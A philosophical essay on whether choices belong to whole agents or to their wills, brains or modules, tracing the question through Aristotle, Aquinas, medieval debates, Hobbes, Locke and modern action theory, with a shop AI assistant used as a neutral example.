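# Why choices belong to agents and not to their faculties

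## The difference between an agent, its powers and its parts

People attribute choices to persons, and also to things in or about persons, such as a will, a brain or a stubborn streak. Philosophers of action, who study the difference between doing something and having something happen to you, ask whether the second way of speaking can be literally true. Aristotle raised this question about the soul, and John Locke raised it about the will in the late seventeenth century. More recently, philosophers have used it to challenge neuroscientists who write that brains decide. It also arises for software that engineers assemble from separable programs.

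Three statements show the range of cases. A woman turns down a well-paid job in another city, and a friend says, "her will chose". A neuroscientist who was scanning her at the time says, "her brain decided". An online shop's automatic assistant, built from several programs, refunds a customer, and an engineer reading the logs says, "the planner module picked the refund".

Each sentence attributes the choice to something other than the woman or the assistant as a whole. But a will, a brain and a planning program are very different sorts of thing, and much of the confusion comes from arguing about them as if they were the same, so the terms need to be defined first.

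An agent is something that acts and can be credited with its actions. Alvarez (2013), in *Agency and Two-way Powers*, notes that the everyday notion includes plants and even lifeless things, since all of them make things happen. She also warns against relying on the verb "do" to identify actions. Fainting, falling asleep and turning sugar into fat are all things people do, but they are not people's actions, and she assigns some of them to "sub-personal" systems, meaning systems in parts of a person, such as the digestive system. Someone who says that only whole agents choose can therefore accept that parts do things, as when stomachs digest and hearts pump. The dispute is over whether parts can also choose.

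### Powers, exercises and vehicles

A power is what a thing is able to do or undergo. In *Of Power*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), Locke distinguishes active powers to make a change from passive powers to receive one. In his example, fire has the active power to melt gold, and gold has the passive power to be melted. Locke did not find the distinction easy to apply. A billiard ball that knocks another ball looks active, but it only passes on the motion it received from the cue. He thought people get their clearest idea of active power from noticing that they can move their own limbs by willing to.

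An agent's power is usually called an "ability". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restricts the term to powers that relate an agent to an action, so speaking French is an ability but understanding French is not. Most of the writers below use it more broadly, for anything an agent can do, perceive or understand.

To exercise a power is to do what it is a power to do. Singing is the exercise of the ability to sing, and a singer asleep on a train has that ability without exercising it. In *Fourth Lecture. Determinism and Mind*, the English philosopher Anthony Kenny, chalk in hand, told his audience that he had not thrown it into the third row thirty seconds earlier, but that he could have. Not throwing it did not take the power away. The same lecture also describes a success without the ability. Kenny could never remember whether "seize" is an exception to the rule about "i" before "e",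 so he usually tossed a coin, and from time to time he spelled the word correctly without being able to spell it. Anyone who holds that an ability is just its performances has trouble describing either the unexercised power or the lucky success.

The vehicle of a power is the ingredient or structure that gives a thing the power. Kenny's example is whisky, which has the power to intoxicate. The power is exercised when somebody gets drunk on the whisky, which never happens if the bottle stays sealed. The vehicle is the alcohol. A chemist can distil and weigh the alcohol, but not the power to intoxicate. In Kenny's *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain* (2013), the example is a car, which can slow down when the driver touches the pedal. The vehicle of this ability is the brake mechanism, which is concrete and more or less tangible, whereas an ability "has neither length nor breadth nor location".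 Kenny's chapter *Abilities, Faculties, Powers, and Dispositions* calls this "a category difference, not a difference like that between solid and shadow", so a power is not a very thin sort of object.

In political theory, Peter Morriss called the reduction of people's power to their resources the "vehicle fallacy". Keith Dowding has replied that it is not a fallacy if one measures the resources in the right way. This is fair as a point about measurement, since a customs officer can learn how strong whisky is by measuring its alcohol. But the officer is measuring an ingredient and inferring from it what the drink can do.

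The whisky example raises a harder problem. Pure alcohol intoxicates too, so although the alcohol is not the power to intoxicate, it has the same power that whisky has. A car's brakes, by contrast, do not have the car's power to slow from sixty to thirty. On a garage bench they can grip a disc, but they cannot slow down, because they are not travelling. So even if a power is distinct from its vehicle, the vehicle may also have the power. Kenny holds that the brain, along with other parts of the nervous system, is the vehicle of the human mind, and also that the human being, not the brain, owns mental capacities. The second claim does not follow from the first. It needs a separate argument that the brain, like the brakes and unlike the alcohol, lacks the powers of which it is the vehicle.

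A faculty is a general mental power such as will or understanding. For Kenny, the intellect is the capacity to acquire and exercise intellectual abilities, above all the mastery of a language, and the will is the capacity to freely pursue goals that the intellect formulates. Such capacities are more basic than ordinary skills. Kenny's lecture illustrates this with a joke about a job applicant who says he can speak Russian because he has the ability to learn it. The applicant has the faculty but not the skill. Locke similarly defines the will as the power to begin, hold back, continue or end one's thoughts and movements by a thought that orders them, and he calls the exercise of this power volition. On both accounts, "her will" refers to something a woman is able to do. Some writers instead use "faculty" for a mechanism in the head, and what is true of a power may not be true of a mechanism.

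### Parts and modules

A part is a component of a thing, such as a hand, a brain or a circuit board. A surgeon who removes a patient's eye can put it in a dish, but can't put the patient's sight there with it. Sight in that eye was something the patient was able to do, not another part alongside the eyeball, the optic nerve and the visual areas of the brain.

A person can also lose parts and powers separately. Someone who loses one eye can still see, and someone with two healthy eyes may be blind because of damage to the optic nerve or brain. Somebody in a pitch-dark room still has both eyes and sight, but lacks the opportunity to use them. Kenny, whom Alvarez follows here, treats ability as internal to the agent and opportunity as external. He admits that the boundary is hard to draw, since an illness, like a prison, can stop someone exercising an ability without removing it.

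The Oxford philosopher Peter Hacker, who writes in the tradition of Wittgenstein, applies the same distinction to the mind. His *Human Beings* argues that head, torso and limbs are parts of a person, while to have a mind is to have a distinctive range of powers. Losing one's mind, unlike losing a leg, does not mean losing a thing that could be found somewhere. Hacker adds that nearly every English idiom containing "mind" can be paraphrased without the word. For example, to make up one's mind is to decide, and to have half a mind to do something is to feel inclined to do it. Such talk is harmless, and "her will chose" can be harmless in the same way. If the friend only means that the woman chose, perhaps against some resistance, the friend may well be right. The phrase becomes misleading when somebody takes "will" to name the thing that did the choosing.

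A module is a part with its own function that somebody could remove, replace or run separately. The battery in a torch is a module. So is the shop's planner, if the engineer can take it out, replace it with one from another supplier, or run it on a test machine with invented customers. The name alone doesn't show whether something is a module, because the same word may refer to a part in one setting and a power in another. A computer's memory is a set of chips, while a person's memory is her ability to recall what she has learned or lived through. "The planner" can mean a separate program, or it can be a loose way of saying that the assistant is able to plan, in which case it doesn't refer to a component that anyone could replace.

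### Two-way powers

A flame next to dry paper burns it, and a plant with light and water grows. In both cases, the circumstances determine what happens. Raising an arm seems different, because the person can also leave it where it is. The *Introduction* (2026) to a journal issue on the subject defines a two-way power as "a single, unified power to do something or its opposite".

Alvarez contrasts cooking omelettes with hearing. A competent cook with eggs, a pan and free hands can choose whether to make an omelette. Hearing is a one-way power: a person with working ears who is in earshot of a sound will hear it if nothing interferes. She can avoid hearing it only by changing those conditions, for example by blocking her ears.

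Drawing on Aristotle, Alvarez argues that a two-way power cannot be built from two one-way powers, such as one to cook and one not to cook. A one-way power necessarily manifests whenever its conditions are met. If a cook had both powers and the conditions for both were met, the cook would cook and not cook at the same time, which is impossible.

The argument assumes that the two powers have the same conditions, so an account that gives them different conditions can avoid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* reads Locke as giving a free person two conditional powers: to do the thing if she wills to do it, and to hold back if she wills to hold back. Since she does not will both at once, the two never clash. Alvarez replies that conditional accounts of this general kind change the subject, because they make the ability to act otherwise depend on factors outside the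 agent's control and so leave her, in effect, with a one-way power.

Philosophers usually count choice as a two-way power because without such a power an agent seems to have nothing to settle. If the offer, the woman's mood and her beliefs produced her refusal as a flame produces burning, many would hesitate to say that she chose. The *Introduction* traces the will as a two-way power of choice to late Stoic thought, from which it passed through Augustine to the Latin Middle Ages. Around 1300 John Duns Scotus held that the will can choose a thing, choose its opposite, or make no choice. Aristotle's model was a craft. The same medical knowledge enables a doctor to heal or harm a patient, so something further has to determine which happens. Aristotle proposed that this was desire or choice.

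For Aristotle, choice determines which way a skill is used, while in the later tradition choosing is itself the exercise of a two-way power. On both views, the power does not settle the matter by itself. As Alvarez puts it, whether a two-way power is manifested depends on the thing that has it. This is why the idea appeals to people who think that only agents choose. Philosophers dispute whether such powers exist, and Steward (2020), in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, defends them against the charge that they reduce to one-way powers.

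### Three contrasts

An agent differs from its powers, from its parts and from its mental states, and it differs from each in its own way.

An agent and a power are different kinds of thing. The woman is a living thing, and her will is an ability she has. Locke's objection to "her will chose" rests on this difference, since he holds that powers belong to agents and do not act. If he is right, the sentence taken literally is a category mistake, because it ascribes to something a feature that nothing of its kind could have or lack. Asking whether a talent for chess is left-handed makes the same mistake.

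An agent differs from its parts as a whole differs from its components, and here both are objects. A brain has a weight and a temperature, and it does many things, so Locke's complaint doesn't apply to "her brain decided". Anyone who objects to that sentence has to show that deciding in particular belongs to the whole creature. Ascribing it to a part would then be what critics call the mereological fallacy. No general rule about parts and wholes can show this. If a woman's hand is bleeding, then she is bleeding, and both statements are literally true. But if she has hurt her hand, she has hurt herself, while the hand, as Hacker observes, has not hurt itself. One therefore has to ask of each verb whether it can apply to the part, the whole or both.

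A mental state is a condition that someone is in, such as the woman's desire to stay near her parents or her dread of the move. Her dread is neither a part of her nor one of her abilities. It is also a much more plausible cause than a bare ability. Even Locke, who denied that one power operates on another, granted that an actual thought may cause a volition, much as singing a tune may cause a dance. So someone who agrees with him that a will cannot choose may still say that the woman's dread and beliefs caused her refusal. But if these states do all the causing, it is unclear what is left for her to do, and distinguishing her from her faculties and organs does not resolve this.

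If one of these arguments succeeds, the others may still fail. Even if neuroscientists established that brains decide, a will would still be a power. And if philosophers established that desires cause every action, it would not follow that a desire or a frontal lobe chooses anything.

"The planner module picked the refund" is a claim about a part, like the claim about the brain. But while nobody doubts that the woman is an agent, with the shop's assistant we first have to say what the whole is (the programs, the programs together with the accounts they control, or the shop) and whether that whole chooses anything.

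### Freedom, responsibility and explanation

A locked door can take away a person's freedom to leave a room without changing her will. The door is therefore relevant to her freedom if freedom belongs to the person, but irrelevant if it belongs to the will. Someone who looks for freedom in the brain will be inclined to treat every orderly process among the neurons as evidence against it, but inferring what the person can and cannot do from those processes requires a further premise.

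Responsibility also belongs to the agent. Hacker holds that people are answerable for what they do because they can act for reasons. The woman can say why she refused the job, and she can come to regret refusing it. Even an unintended result can be credited to an agent. In Alvarez's example, someone deliberately presses a button and unknowingly starts a war. They had no ability to start a war on purpose, but starting it was still an instance of their agency, because they did it by exercising a two-way power to press the button. The finger was only the part they pressed it with. In the shop, the engineer's sentence may only locate a fault, which is useful. But if people take it as an answer to who is to blame for the lost money, it draws attention away from those who selected the planner and connected it to the payment system.

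"Her will chose" explains very little if her will is her power to choose, since everyone already knew that she chose and was able to. Naming the vehicle of a power explains more. For example, alcohol explains why whisky intoxicates and water does not. "Her brain decided" can seem to offer some of this kind of explanation, but Kenny thinks that it often doesn't. If a scientist describes the brain as asking questions and solving problems, the brain has become a homunculus, an inner agent meant to explain what the whole agent does. Kenny's example is Descartes's account of seeing, in which the soul encounters an image in the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain. The account seems to explain something only if one imagines the soul looking at the image as a person looks at a picture. But how a person sees things was the puzzle, and it "turns up grinning and unexplained in the shape of the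 manikin". This is a good objection to any theory that explains a woman's decision by saying that her brain decided. It does not apply to a theory that describes the brain in terms of cells and signals, just as it does not apply to a chemist's account of alcohol.

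## Aristotle and Aquinas on acting by means of a part

In *De Anima*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle denied that the soul itself moves. By "soul" he meant whatever makes a living body alive and capable of what living things of its kind do, so plants have souls too. He considered the objection that people say the soul is angry or afraid, and that it perceives and thinks, and that anger and fear seem to be movements. He answered that the soul may start a movement that takes place in the body. Anger, for example, may be a movement of the heart. He added that calling the soul angry is as inexact as saying that it weaves webs or builds houses. He thought it better to say that the man pities, learns or thinks "with his soul" than to say that the soul does these things.

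A soul cannot weave, because weaving takes hands and a loom, and a soul has no hands. Aristotle describes anger as both a desire to return pain for pain and a boiling of the blood around the heart. Only something with blood can therefore get angry, so the man gets angry rather than his soul.

### What "with" means

Shields (1988), in *Soul as Subject in Aristotle's De Anima*, takes the "with" in "with his soul" to be causal, so that a man thinks because his soul is in a certain state. He rejects the reading that makes the soul the man's tool, as a saw is a carpenter's, because Aristotle thought that the body is the soul's instrument. Shields compares a typist, who uses a typewriter but types because of activity in the brain, and we still say that the typist types, not the brain.

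Carter argues in *Does the Soul Weave* that Aristotle thought it true that the soul weaves, though commentators have usually assumed he thought it false. On Carter's reading, Aristotle claims that if anger is a movement of the heart that the soul brings about, then saying that the soul is angry is like saying that it weaves. When someone weaves, the movement takes place in the cloth and the weaver does not undergo it, so the soul could weave, or be angry, without moving. Carter adds that Aristotle elsewhere traces a cure back from the doctor's hands to the knowledge of health in the doctor's soul, and says that this knowledge is what produces health.

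The opposing view goes back to Alexander of Aphrodisias, who wrote commentaries on Aristotle around AD 200. He argued that a weaver weaves in virtue of a skill, but the skill does not weave, and that the same is true of the soul. Carter replies that Aristotle only needed to deny that the soul gets woven.

Carter is probably right that Aristotle was not imposing a ban. Aristotle only called the other way of speaking "perhaps better", and elsewhere he freely says that the soul knows things. But the source of an action need not be what performs it. When a doctor prescribes an injection and a nurse gives it, the doctor is its source. So Alexander's point about skills is a good one, even if Aristotle never meant to make it.

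Aristotle went on to say that mind is different. It seems to be an independent substance implanted in the soul, and nothing seems able to destroy it. Old people's thinking often fails, but Aristotle explained this by comparison with sight. An old man with a young man's eye would see as well as the young man, so what has decayed is the organ. In the same way, thinking declines because some other inward part decays, while mind itself is unaffected. Yet he attributed thinking, loving and hating to "that which has mind, so far as it has it", rather than to mind itself. If mind is an independent substance, it is unclear why its activity should count as the man's own.

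### Aquinas's rule

Some sixteen centuries later, the Dominican theologian Thomas Aquinas turned Aristotle's advice into a general rule in *Whether justice is always towards one another*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*. He argued that justice holds between beings that can act, and that actions belong to "supposits and wholes", not, strictly speaking, to parts, forms or powers. A supposit is a complete individual that exists in its own right, such as a horse, a woman or a fire. Under this rule, a man strikes by means of his hand, and fire makes things hot by means of its heat.

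It follows that there is no justice inside one man. Aquinas considered it a metaphor to say that justice prevails in a man when his reason commands his anger and desires, because this speaks of his powers as though each were an agent.

Aquinas gave his reason for the rule in another article, *Whether the essence of the soul is its power*: "to act belongs to what exists". Heat exists only as the heat of something, so it can't act by itself. This argument is good for powers but weaker for hands, which are solid objects. For hands, Aquinas relied on a further doctrine, which Kahm (2017) sets out in *Aquinas and Aristotelians on Whether the Soul Is a Group of Powers*. Each living thing has only one substantial form, which makes it the kind of thing it is. In an animal this form is the soul, and it informs every part equally, so there is no more soul in an eye than in an intestine. A hand is therefore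 not an individual in its own right. People who don't accept this doctrine have less reason to accept the rule about parts. A heart can keep beating for a while after it is removed from an animal, which suggests that the heart itself does the beating.

Aquinas gave organs more credit in a different passage, which Pasanek (2011) includes in a collection of metaphors for the mind. He said that what a part does is attributed to the whole through the part, as when a man sees with his eye or feels with his hand. The eye does something, and since it belongs to the man, he does it too. Aquinas added that a hot thing does not give heat "by its heat" in the same sense, because heat, strictly speaking, does not give heat. The phrase "by its heat" only describes how the hot thing acts.

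Aquinas held that we may say the soul understands, as we say the eye sees, although it is more correct to say that the man understands through his soul. He could not have compared the soul to heat, because he believed that the soul goes on existing after the body dies, whereas heat cannot exist unless something is hot. He therefore allowed a looser sense in which a part acts, because he needed one for the soul.

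### The argument that this man understands

In his discussion of human nature in the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas distinguished three ways of attributing an act to something. A thing may act by virtue of its whole self, as a physician heals. It may act by virtue of a part, as a man sees by his eye. Or we may attribute the act to it accidentally, as when we say that something white is building a house, though the builder's colour has nothing to do with his building.

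Aquinas applied this to the statement that Socrates understands. The attribution is not accidental, because Socrates understands as a human being, and being human is essential to him. Plato held that a man is an intellectual soul, so he thought that Socrates understands by virtue of his whole self. Aquinas objected that the same man is aware of both understanding and sensing, and since nobody can sense without a body, the body must be part of the man. The remaining possibility is that Socrates understands by virtue of a part, namely his intellect. Aquinas used "part" for more than hands and eyes. Kahm explains that he counted powers as parts of a "potential whole", the sum of what a soul can do, much as a bailiff's power is part of the power of a royal court.

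He was arguing against Averroes, a twelfth-century philosopher from Córdoba known as "the Commentator" for his commentaries on Aristotle. Aquinas attacked the view that all human beings share one intellect, which exists apart from their bodies. According to Aquinas, Averroes connected this intellect to individual people through general ideas. When Socrates sees a stone, his senses leave images of it in his bodily organs, and the intellect draws the general idea of a stone from them. The idea is then present both in the intellect and, in a way, in Socrates's images, so it links the two.

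Aquinas answered that the images are to the intellect what colours are to sight. The colours someone sees may be on a wall, but nobody thinks the wall sees. By the same reasoning, if Socrates merely had the images, the intellect would understand him or his images, and he would understand nothing. Similarly, a historian may come to understand a siege by reading a soldier's diary, but this doesn't make the soldier understand the siege.

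Others suggested that the act belongs to Socrates because the intellect moves him, and Aquinas had several replies:

- The suggestion gets the order wrong. The intellect moves Socrates only by way of his desires, which depend on what he already understands.
- Understanding stays in whatever understands. It does not pass into something else, as heat passes from a fire into a pot.
- We attribute a mover's action to the thing moved only when that thing is an instrument, as we attribute a carpenter's cutting to his saw. Socrates would be the saw.
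- A part's action belongs to the whole, but not to another part. A hand does not see because an eye does.

He concluded that this man understands only if the intellectual principle is his own form, as Aristotle had taught.

The argument starts from the premise that "each one is conscious that it is himself who understands". Someone who believed in a shared intellect could reply that people might be aware of thinking without being aware of what does the thinking, but they would then have to explain why everyone makes the same mistake. They could also object to the comparison between Socrates and a wall, because a wall has no control over who looks at it, while Socrates can call a stone to mind when he wants to think about stones. On their view, perhaps Socrates uses the shared intellect as several people might use one tool.

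### Sharing an eye, a rope or an intellect

Aquinas considered shared tools in the next article. He counted the agents and the actions separately:

| Case | Agents | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| One man touches several things with his two hands | One | Two |
| Many men draw a ship with one rope | Many | One |
| A smith strikes with one hammer | One | One |
| Two men with separate intellects share one eye | Two | One |
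| Two men share one intellect | One | One |

The rope and the eye show that people can share an instrument and remain separate agents. If an intellect were like a rope, Socrates and Plato could share it and still be two people who understand. Aquinas rejected the comparison because the intellect ranks above everything else in a man, and the senses obey it. If the two men share an intellect, they have only its instruments separately, so there is only one being who understands. Having separate images of stones would not make them two such beings. One man can draw a single idea of a stone from many different images, and a shared intellect would do the same with the images of different men.

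We can test this argument with two shopkeepers who share a calculator. Each adds up her own takings, and nobody would say that only one of them is adding. But each chooses what to enter and knows what the answer is for. Socrates and Plato could consult a shared intellect in this way only if each already had some understanding of his own, and neither has any if all understanding takes place in the shared intellect. The argument therefore succeeds against a theory that puts all understanding outside the individual, but it doesn't show that people cannot share something that does part of their thinking.

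### Whether Aquinas turned powers into agents

In this argument Aquinas compared the intellect to a principal agent and the senses to its instruments, though by his own rule no power is an agent. Kahm quotes a similar passage from a late commentary, where Aquinas said that a higher power moves a lower one as its instrument, as a builder cuts with a saw. Aquinas also held that the will moves the intellect. Vucu (2020), in *Causal Powers as Accidents*, mentions another scholar's observation that Aquinas described the will as acting in the manner of an agent cause.

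His account of what powers are makes this look worse, because he insisted that the soul's powers are really distinct from its essence, that is, from what the soul fundamentally is. He had two main arguments:

- A power belongs to the same category as its exercise. Thinking and seeing are not substances, so the powers to think and see are not substances either. *Are the Soul's Powers Its Essence* (2025), a summary of an earlier version of the argument, traces this to the principle that a cause must resemble its immediate effect.
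- The soul's essence is what makes a body actually alive. If it were also the immediate source of seeing and thinking, a living thing would see and think for as long as it lived. People sleep, so the powers must be something other than the essence.

Aquinas concluded that powers are accidents, meaning features outside a thing's essence, and that they belong to the category of qualities. But a thing cannot lose its powers and still be what it is. Vucu contrasts a pot, which can cool down and still be a pot, with fire, which is always hot because of what it is. In the same way, anything with a human soul has an intellect and a will.

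On Aquinas's account, the will, the intellect and the soul are really distinct, and the will moves the intellect. This doesn't make them separate agents inside a person, because being distinct from a thing is not enough to make something an agent. Aquinas also held that a fire's heat is distinct from the fire's essence, but he denied that the heat itself heats anything.

Vucu's best answer relies on the distinction between efficient and formal causes. An efficient cause brings something about, as a builder brings about a house. A formal cause makes something the kind of thing it is, as its shape makes a lump of clay a cup. When fire heats a pot, the fire is the efficient cause. Its heat is only a formal cause, which makes the fire's action heating rather than, say, lighting up the room. Only the whole thing brings anything about, and its powers determine what sort of thing it does.

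Suppose the woman with the job offer keeps turning her thoughts back to it because she wants to give an answer by Friday. Aquinas would say that her will moves her intellect. If we extend Vucu's account to this case, only the woman acts. She makes herself think about the offer, and the mention of her will indicates that she does so because she wants to.

This answer fits Aquinas's rule, but not everything he wrote. Fire acts on a separate thing, the pot, whereas here one power affects another in the same person. Vucu also notes that Aquinas sometimes called powers the instruments of a principal agent. A saw does cut, so an instrument seems to be more than a formal cause. The answer works best as a test for Aquinas's language about powers. If we can restate what the will does to the intellect as something the woman does, we have not added a second agent. Locke's later attack on faculties that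 act is fair against people who cannot restate their claims in this way.

### Whether the powers are distinct things

Many medieval philosophers thought that Aquinas had multiplied entities for no good reason, and Leibniz was still commenting on the dispute some four centuries later. As Bobovnik explains in *Ockham's Flying Soul* (2024), Henry of Ghent, who taught shortly after Aquinas, argued that the theory leads to an infinite regress. If fire is not itself able to heat and needs a distinct power to do so, then it also needs another power to use that one, and so on without end. Henry concluded that the soul is its powers, and that we call it by different names because it is related to different acts.

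Henry also replied to the argument from sleep. Fire is always able to heat, but it heats nothing until something is nearby. In the same way, a soul could be identical with its powers and still need an object before it could exercise them. This is a serious objection to Aquinas. The regress is less convincing, because it assumes that fire uses its heat as a man uses a saw. If "by its heat" only describes how the fire acts, the fire needs no further power to use its heat.

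William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century English Franciscan, is the best-known nominalist in the dispute. Nominalists denied that every general word stands for a general thing, and Ockham was also unwilling to posit more things than an explanation needs. According to *Are Memory, Intellect, and Will Really Distinct Powers* (Friedman and Löwe, 2025), he argued on these grounds that the rational soul, the intellect and the will are one thing, which can both think and will.

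He did not treat all powers in this way. According to Friedman and Löwe, he counted two powers as distinct if a person could exercise one but not the other while everything outside the person stayed the same. Sight and hearing are distinct because some people can hear but not see, and the reverse is true of others. By the same rule, someone who could still think but not will anything would be evidence that the intellect and the will are distinct.

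Ockham also rejected Henry's view that powers consist in relations to acts. He said that God could create a single intellective soul and nothing else. That soul would have no objects to think about or want, yet its powers would be complete. Bobovnik thinks that Henry could still ask what such powers would be powers to do. Other philosophers took positions in between. Duns Scotus, for example, gave two accounts (van den Bercken, 2015, *John Duns Scotus in Two Minds About the Powers of the Soul*). In one, the soul and its powers are identical in every way, and in the other they are the same thing in reality but "formally distinct".

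According to *Soul and Its Powers*, an introduction to the dispute, philosophers who identified the soul with its powers made an argument against Aquinas based on freedom. If the will is free and is only an accident of the soul, they argued, then an accident is free and is more perfect than the soul that has it. Aquinas's rule about actions suggests a reply, if we extend it from acting to being free. The man is free by his will, just as fire heats by its heat, but the will itself is not free, just as heat itself is not hot.

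On Ockham's theory, the will is the soul, so it is not a second agent alongside the soul. But this also makes it harder to dismiss "her will chose" as a category mistake. The sentence now means that her soul chose, and a soul, unlike a quality, is at least a candidate for doing things. By Aristotle's advice, it is then better to say that she chose with her soul.

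## Locke's argument that a will cannot choose or be free

Locke allowed people to call the understanding and the will faculties, so long as they did not suppose that these words stood for beings in the soul that did the understanding and the willing. Philosophers said that the will commands the lower faculties, or that it follows the dictates of the understanding, and Locke suspected that this way of speaking had led many people to imagine "so many distinct agents in us", each with its own province and each giving or obeying orders. He blamed this mistake for much of the long dispute over whether the will is free.

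### Hobbes and the bishop

Thomas Hobbes had made a similar complaint in the 1640s, in a dispute with John Bramhall, the Bishop of Derry. They argued in Paris before the Marquis of Newcastle and then continued in writing. Their exchange fills the fifth volume of *The English Works of Thomas Hobbes of Malmesbury*. They agreed that people are free to act or hold back as they will, but Bramhall also believed that the will is free to choose what it wills. Hobbes collected Bramhall's phrases, such as "the will willeth" and "the understanding understandeth", and replied that the whole question depended on whether they were true. When Bramhall wrote that the understanding proposes an object to the will, Hobbes answered that he did not understand the words.

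Hobbes then divided the question in two. He answered that a man is free to do what he wills, just as someone with an appetite is free to eat, but that he is not free to will, just as he is not free to have an appetite.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes defined freedom as the absence of external obstacles to motion, so only bodies can be free. He argued that when people call a road free, they mean that those who walk along it meet no obstacle. In the same way, "free will" can only mean that a man meets no obstacle in doing what he has a will to do. Locke reached much the same conclusion about the phrase. But Hobbes's argument depends on his view that freedom concerns only moving bodies, and anyone who thinks that a soul without a body could make free choices will reject that view.

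Bramhall also had an argument that did not depend on the will acting. Hobbes had begun his first reply with the words "I had once resolved", and Bramhall pointed out that resolving implies "a man's dominion over his own actions". Dominion belongs to the man in this argument. He could have given up every phrase about the will willing and still believed that people are free to choose what they will.

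### The argument step by step

Locke's argument starts from an account of freedom and does not depend on a theory of bodies. He held that a person is free with respect to an action only if she can do it or not do it, according to which of the two she wills. In one of his examples, a man is carried, fast asleep, into a room with someone he has been longing to see, and is then locked in. He wakes up and stays willingly, delighted with the company, but he is not free to leave. In another example, a man on a cliff is free to leap twenty yards down into the sea because he can either leap or stay where he is, even though he cannot leap twenty yards upwards.

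The argument then runs as follows:

1. The will is a power, namely the power to direct one's own thoughts and movements by preferring one course to another.
2. Freedom is also a power, namely the power to do something or not do it, as one wills.
3. Powers belong only to agents.
4. So the will cannot have freedom, because one power would then have another.
5. Nor can the will be unfree, as a prisoner is, because it is not the kind of thing that could be free.

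Locke concluded that it makes no more sense to ask whether a man's will is free than to ask whether his sleep is swift or his virtue square. Only things that move can be swift, and only things with a shape can be square. Virtue has no shape at all. Locke said that nobody takes a tennis ball for a free agent, because it cannot think or prefer moving to lying still. But a ball does move, so he was content to say that it moves by necessity, which he would not have said about a will.

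Locke also compared freedom with riches. People who have riches are rich, but the riches themselves are not. He thought that anyone who knew this and still asked whether riches were rich would deserve the ears of King Midas, who grew donkey's ears in the legend.

### Two claims about powers

Glauser (2003), in *Thinking and Willing in Locke's Theory of Human Freedom*, points out that Locke made two claims. He held that no power has a power, which rules out "her will is free", and that no power acts, which rules out "her will chose".

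Locke supported the second claim mainly by comparison. If we say that the will chooses, he argued, we may as well say that the singing faculty sings and the dancing faculty dances, or that the power of speaking gives orders to the power of singing, which sometimes disobeys. Nobody talks about singing this way. Choosing is a way of thinking, just as dancing is a way of moving, and Locke saw no reason to invent a separate agent for choosing when we don't invent one for dancing.

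An opponent therefore has to say what is special about the will. The obvious answer is that the will directs other powers, whereas the ability to sing directs nothing. Locke himself described the will as a power "to direct the operative faculties of a man", but on his account the man does the directing, by exercising this power. When a woman who is humming decides to stop, she stops. Her ability to choose has not acted on her ability to hum, which is as good as it was before.

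Elsewhere in the chapter, Locke wrote that nothing can operate unless it has the power to operate, and this premise connects the two claims. If a will acted, it would need the power to act. So if no power has a power, no power acts. The reverse does not follow, since someone might grant that powers have certain kinds of powers and still deny that they ever do anything.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz agreed with Locke that faculties do not act. His *New Essays on Human Understanding*, ready for the press in 1704, replies to Locke's *Essay* point by point in a dialogue between a speaker who presents Locke's views and one who gives Leibniz's answers. Jonathan Bennett put it into plainer English in 2005. Leibniz declined to join the medieval dispute over whether the soul's faculties are distinct things. Even if they were, he wrote, it would be extravagant to treat them as agents, because substances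 act through their faculties. Aquinas could have accepted this, since he held that actions belong to wholes, and so could someone who rejected his theory of distinct powers, so Locke's second claim does not depend on the medieval dispute.

Leibniz's agreement is more striking because he had a richer notion of power than Locke. He would call any active power a faculty, but he reserved the word "force" for a power that includes a tendency to act as well as the possibility of acting. This tendency leads to action unless something prevents it. Leibniz still attributed the tendency to a substance, although a critic might have expected such powers to act by themselves.

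### Whether a power can have features of its own

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which Locke thought too obvious to need a defence. He worded it loosely, writing that powers "belong only to agents, and are attributes only of substances". On his own account, gold has the power to be melted, yet gold is not an agent. The premise he needed is that powers belong to substances, meaning things that exist in their own right, and never to other powers.

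Powers can still have features of their own. A magnet's pull may be strong or weak, and a woman's ability to swim may be acquired late in life and rare in her village. Locke's own comparison leaves room for this, because sleep can be deep even though it cannot be swift. So the fact that the will is a power does not by itself show that it cannot be free. One also has to show that freedom, unlike strength, is a feature that no power could have.

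Locke denied that one ability can have another, and his claim holds even for abilities to acquire other abilities. A baby who cannot talk yet is able to learn to talk, and we might call this a power to get a power. But it is the baby who has the ability to learn, and it is she who will later have the ability to talk.

A beginner's grasp of French is a more difficult case for Locke. It may be gone after a summer without practice, and being easily lost looks like a passive power in his sense, a power to receive a change. The thing that has this power seems to be the beginner's French, which is itself an ability. Locke could answer that the power really belongs to the beginner, because saying that she easily loses her French leaves nothing out. That seems right here, and it is hard to think of a case where a similar answer would fail. But the answer is a paraphrase, not a proof, and someone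 who thinks of abilities as real features of the world, which grow and decay, may see no reason to prefer it.

Locke's conclusion doesn't depend on the general premise that powers cannot have powers. He defines freedom as the power to act or not act according to one's own preference, so a tennis ball, which has no preferences, cannot be free. For a will to be free in this sense, it would need to have preferences and carry them out, so it would need a will of its own. Fragility, by contrast, doesn't require a will, so an ability such as a beginner's French can be fragile even though it cannot be free.

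The first premise defines "will", and other people may use the word differently. Ockham identified the will with the soul, so for him a free will would be a free soul, and Locke's premise about powers would not apply. Hobbes called the will an appetite, which is a state someone is in at a particular time. Glauser draws a similar distinction within Locke's theory between the will, which is a disposition, and a volition, which is something actual. In everyday speech, a man who says that his mother's will got her through the winter probably means her determination. Locke's argument does not refute him, because her determination may well explain how she got through.

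### The faculty that digests

Locke also complained that faculties explained nothing. When people asked what digested the meat in our stomachs, the ready answer was the digestive faculty. Similarly, an expulsive faculty got things out of the body, a motive faculty moved it, the understanding understood, and the elective faculty chose. Since Locke took "faculty", "ability" and "power" to be names for the same thing, the answer about digestion meant only that something able to digest had digested, which people already knew. He thought such explanations had done as little for the study of the mind as for medicine.

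Even the plainer version can be informative. If a pupil spells "seize" correctly and her teacher explains that she can spell it, the teacher rules out luck of the kind Kenny had with his coin and gives us a reason to expect the same result tomorrow, but doesn't explain how the pupil does it.

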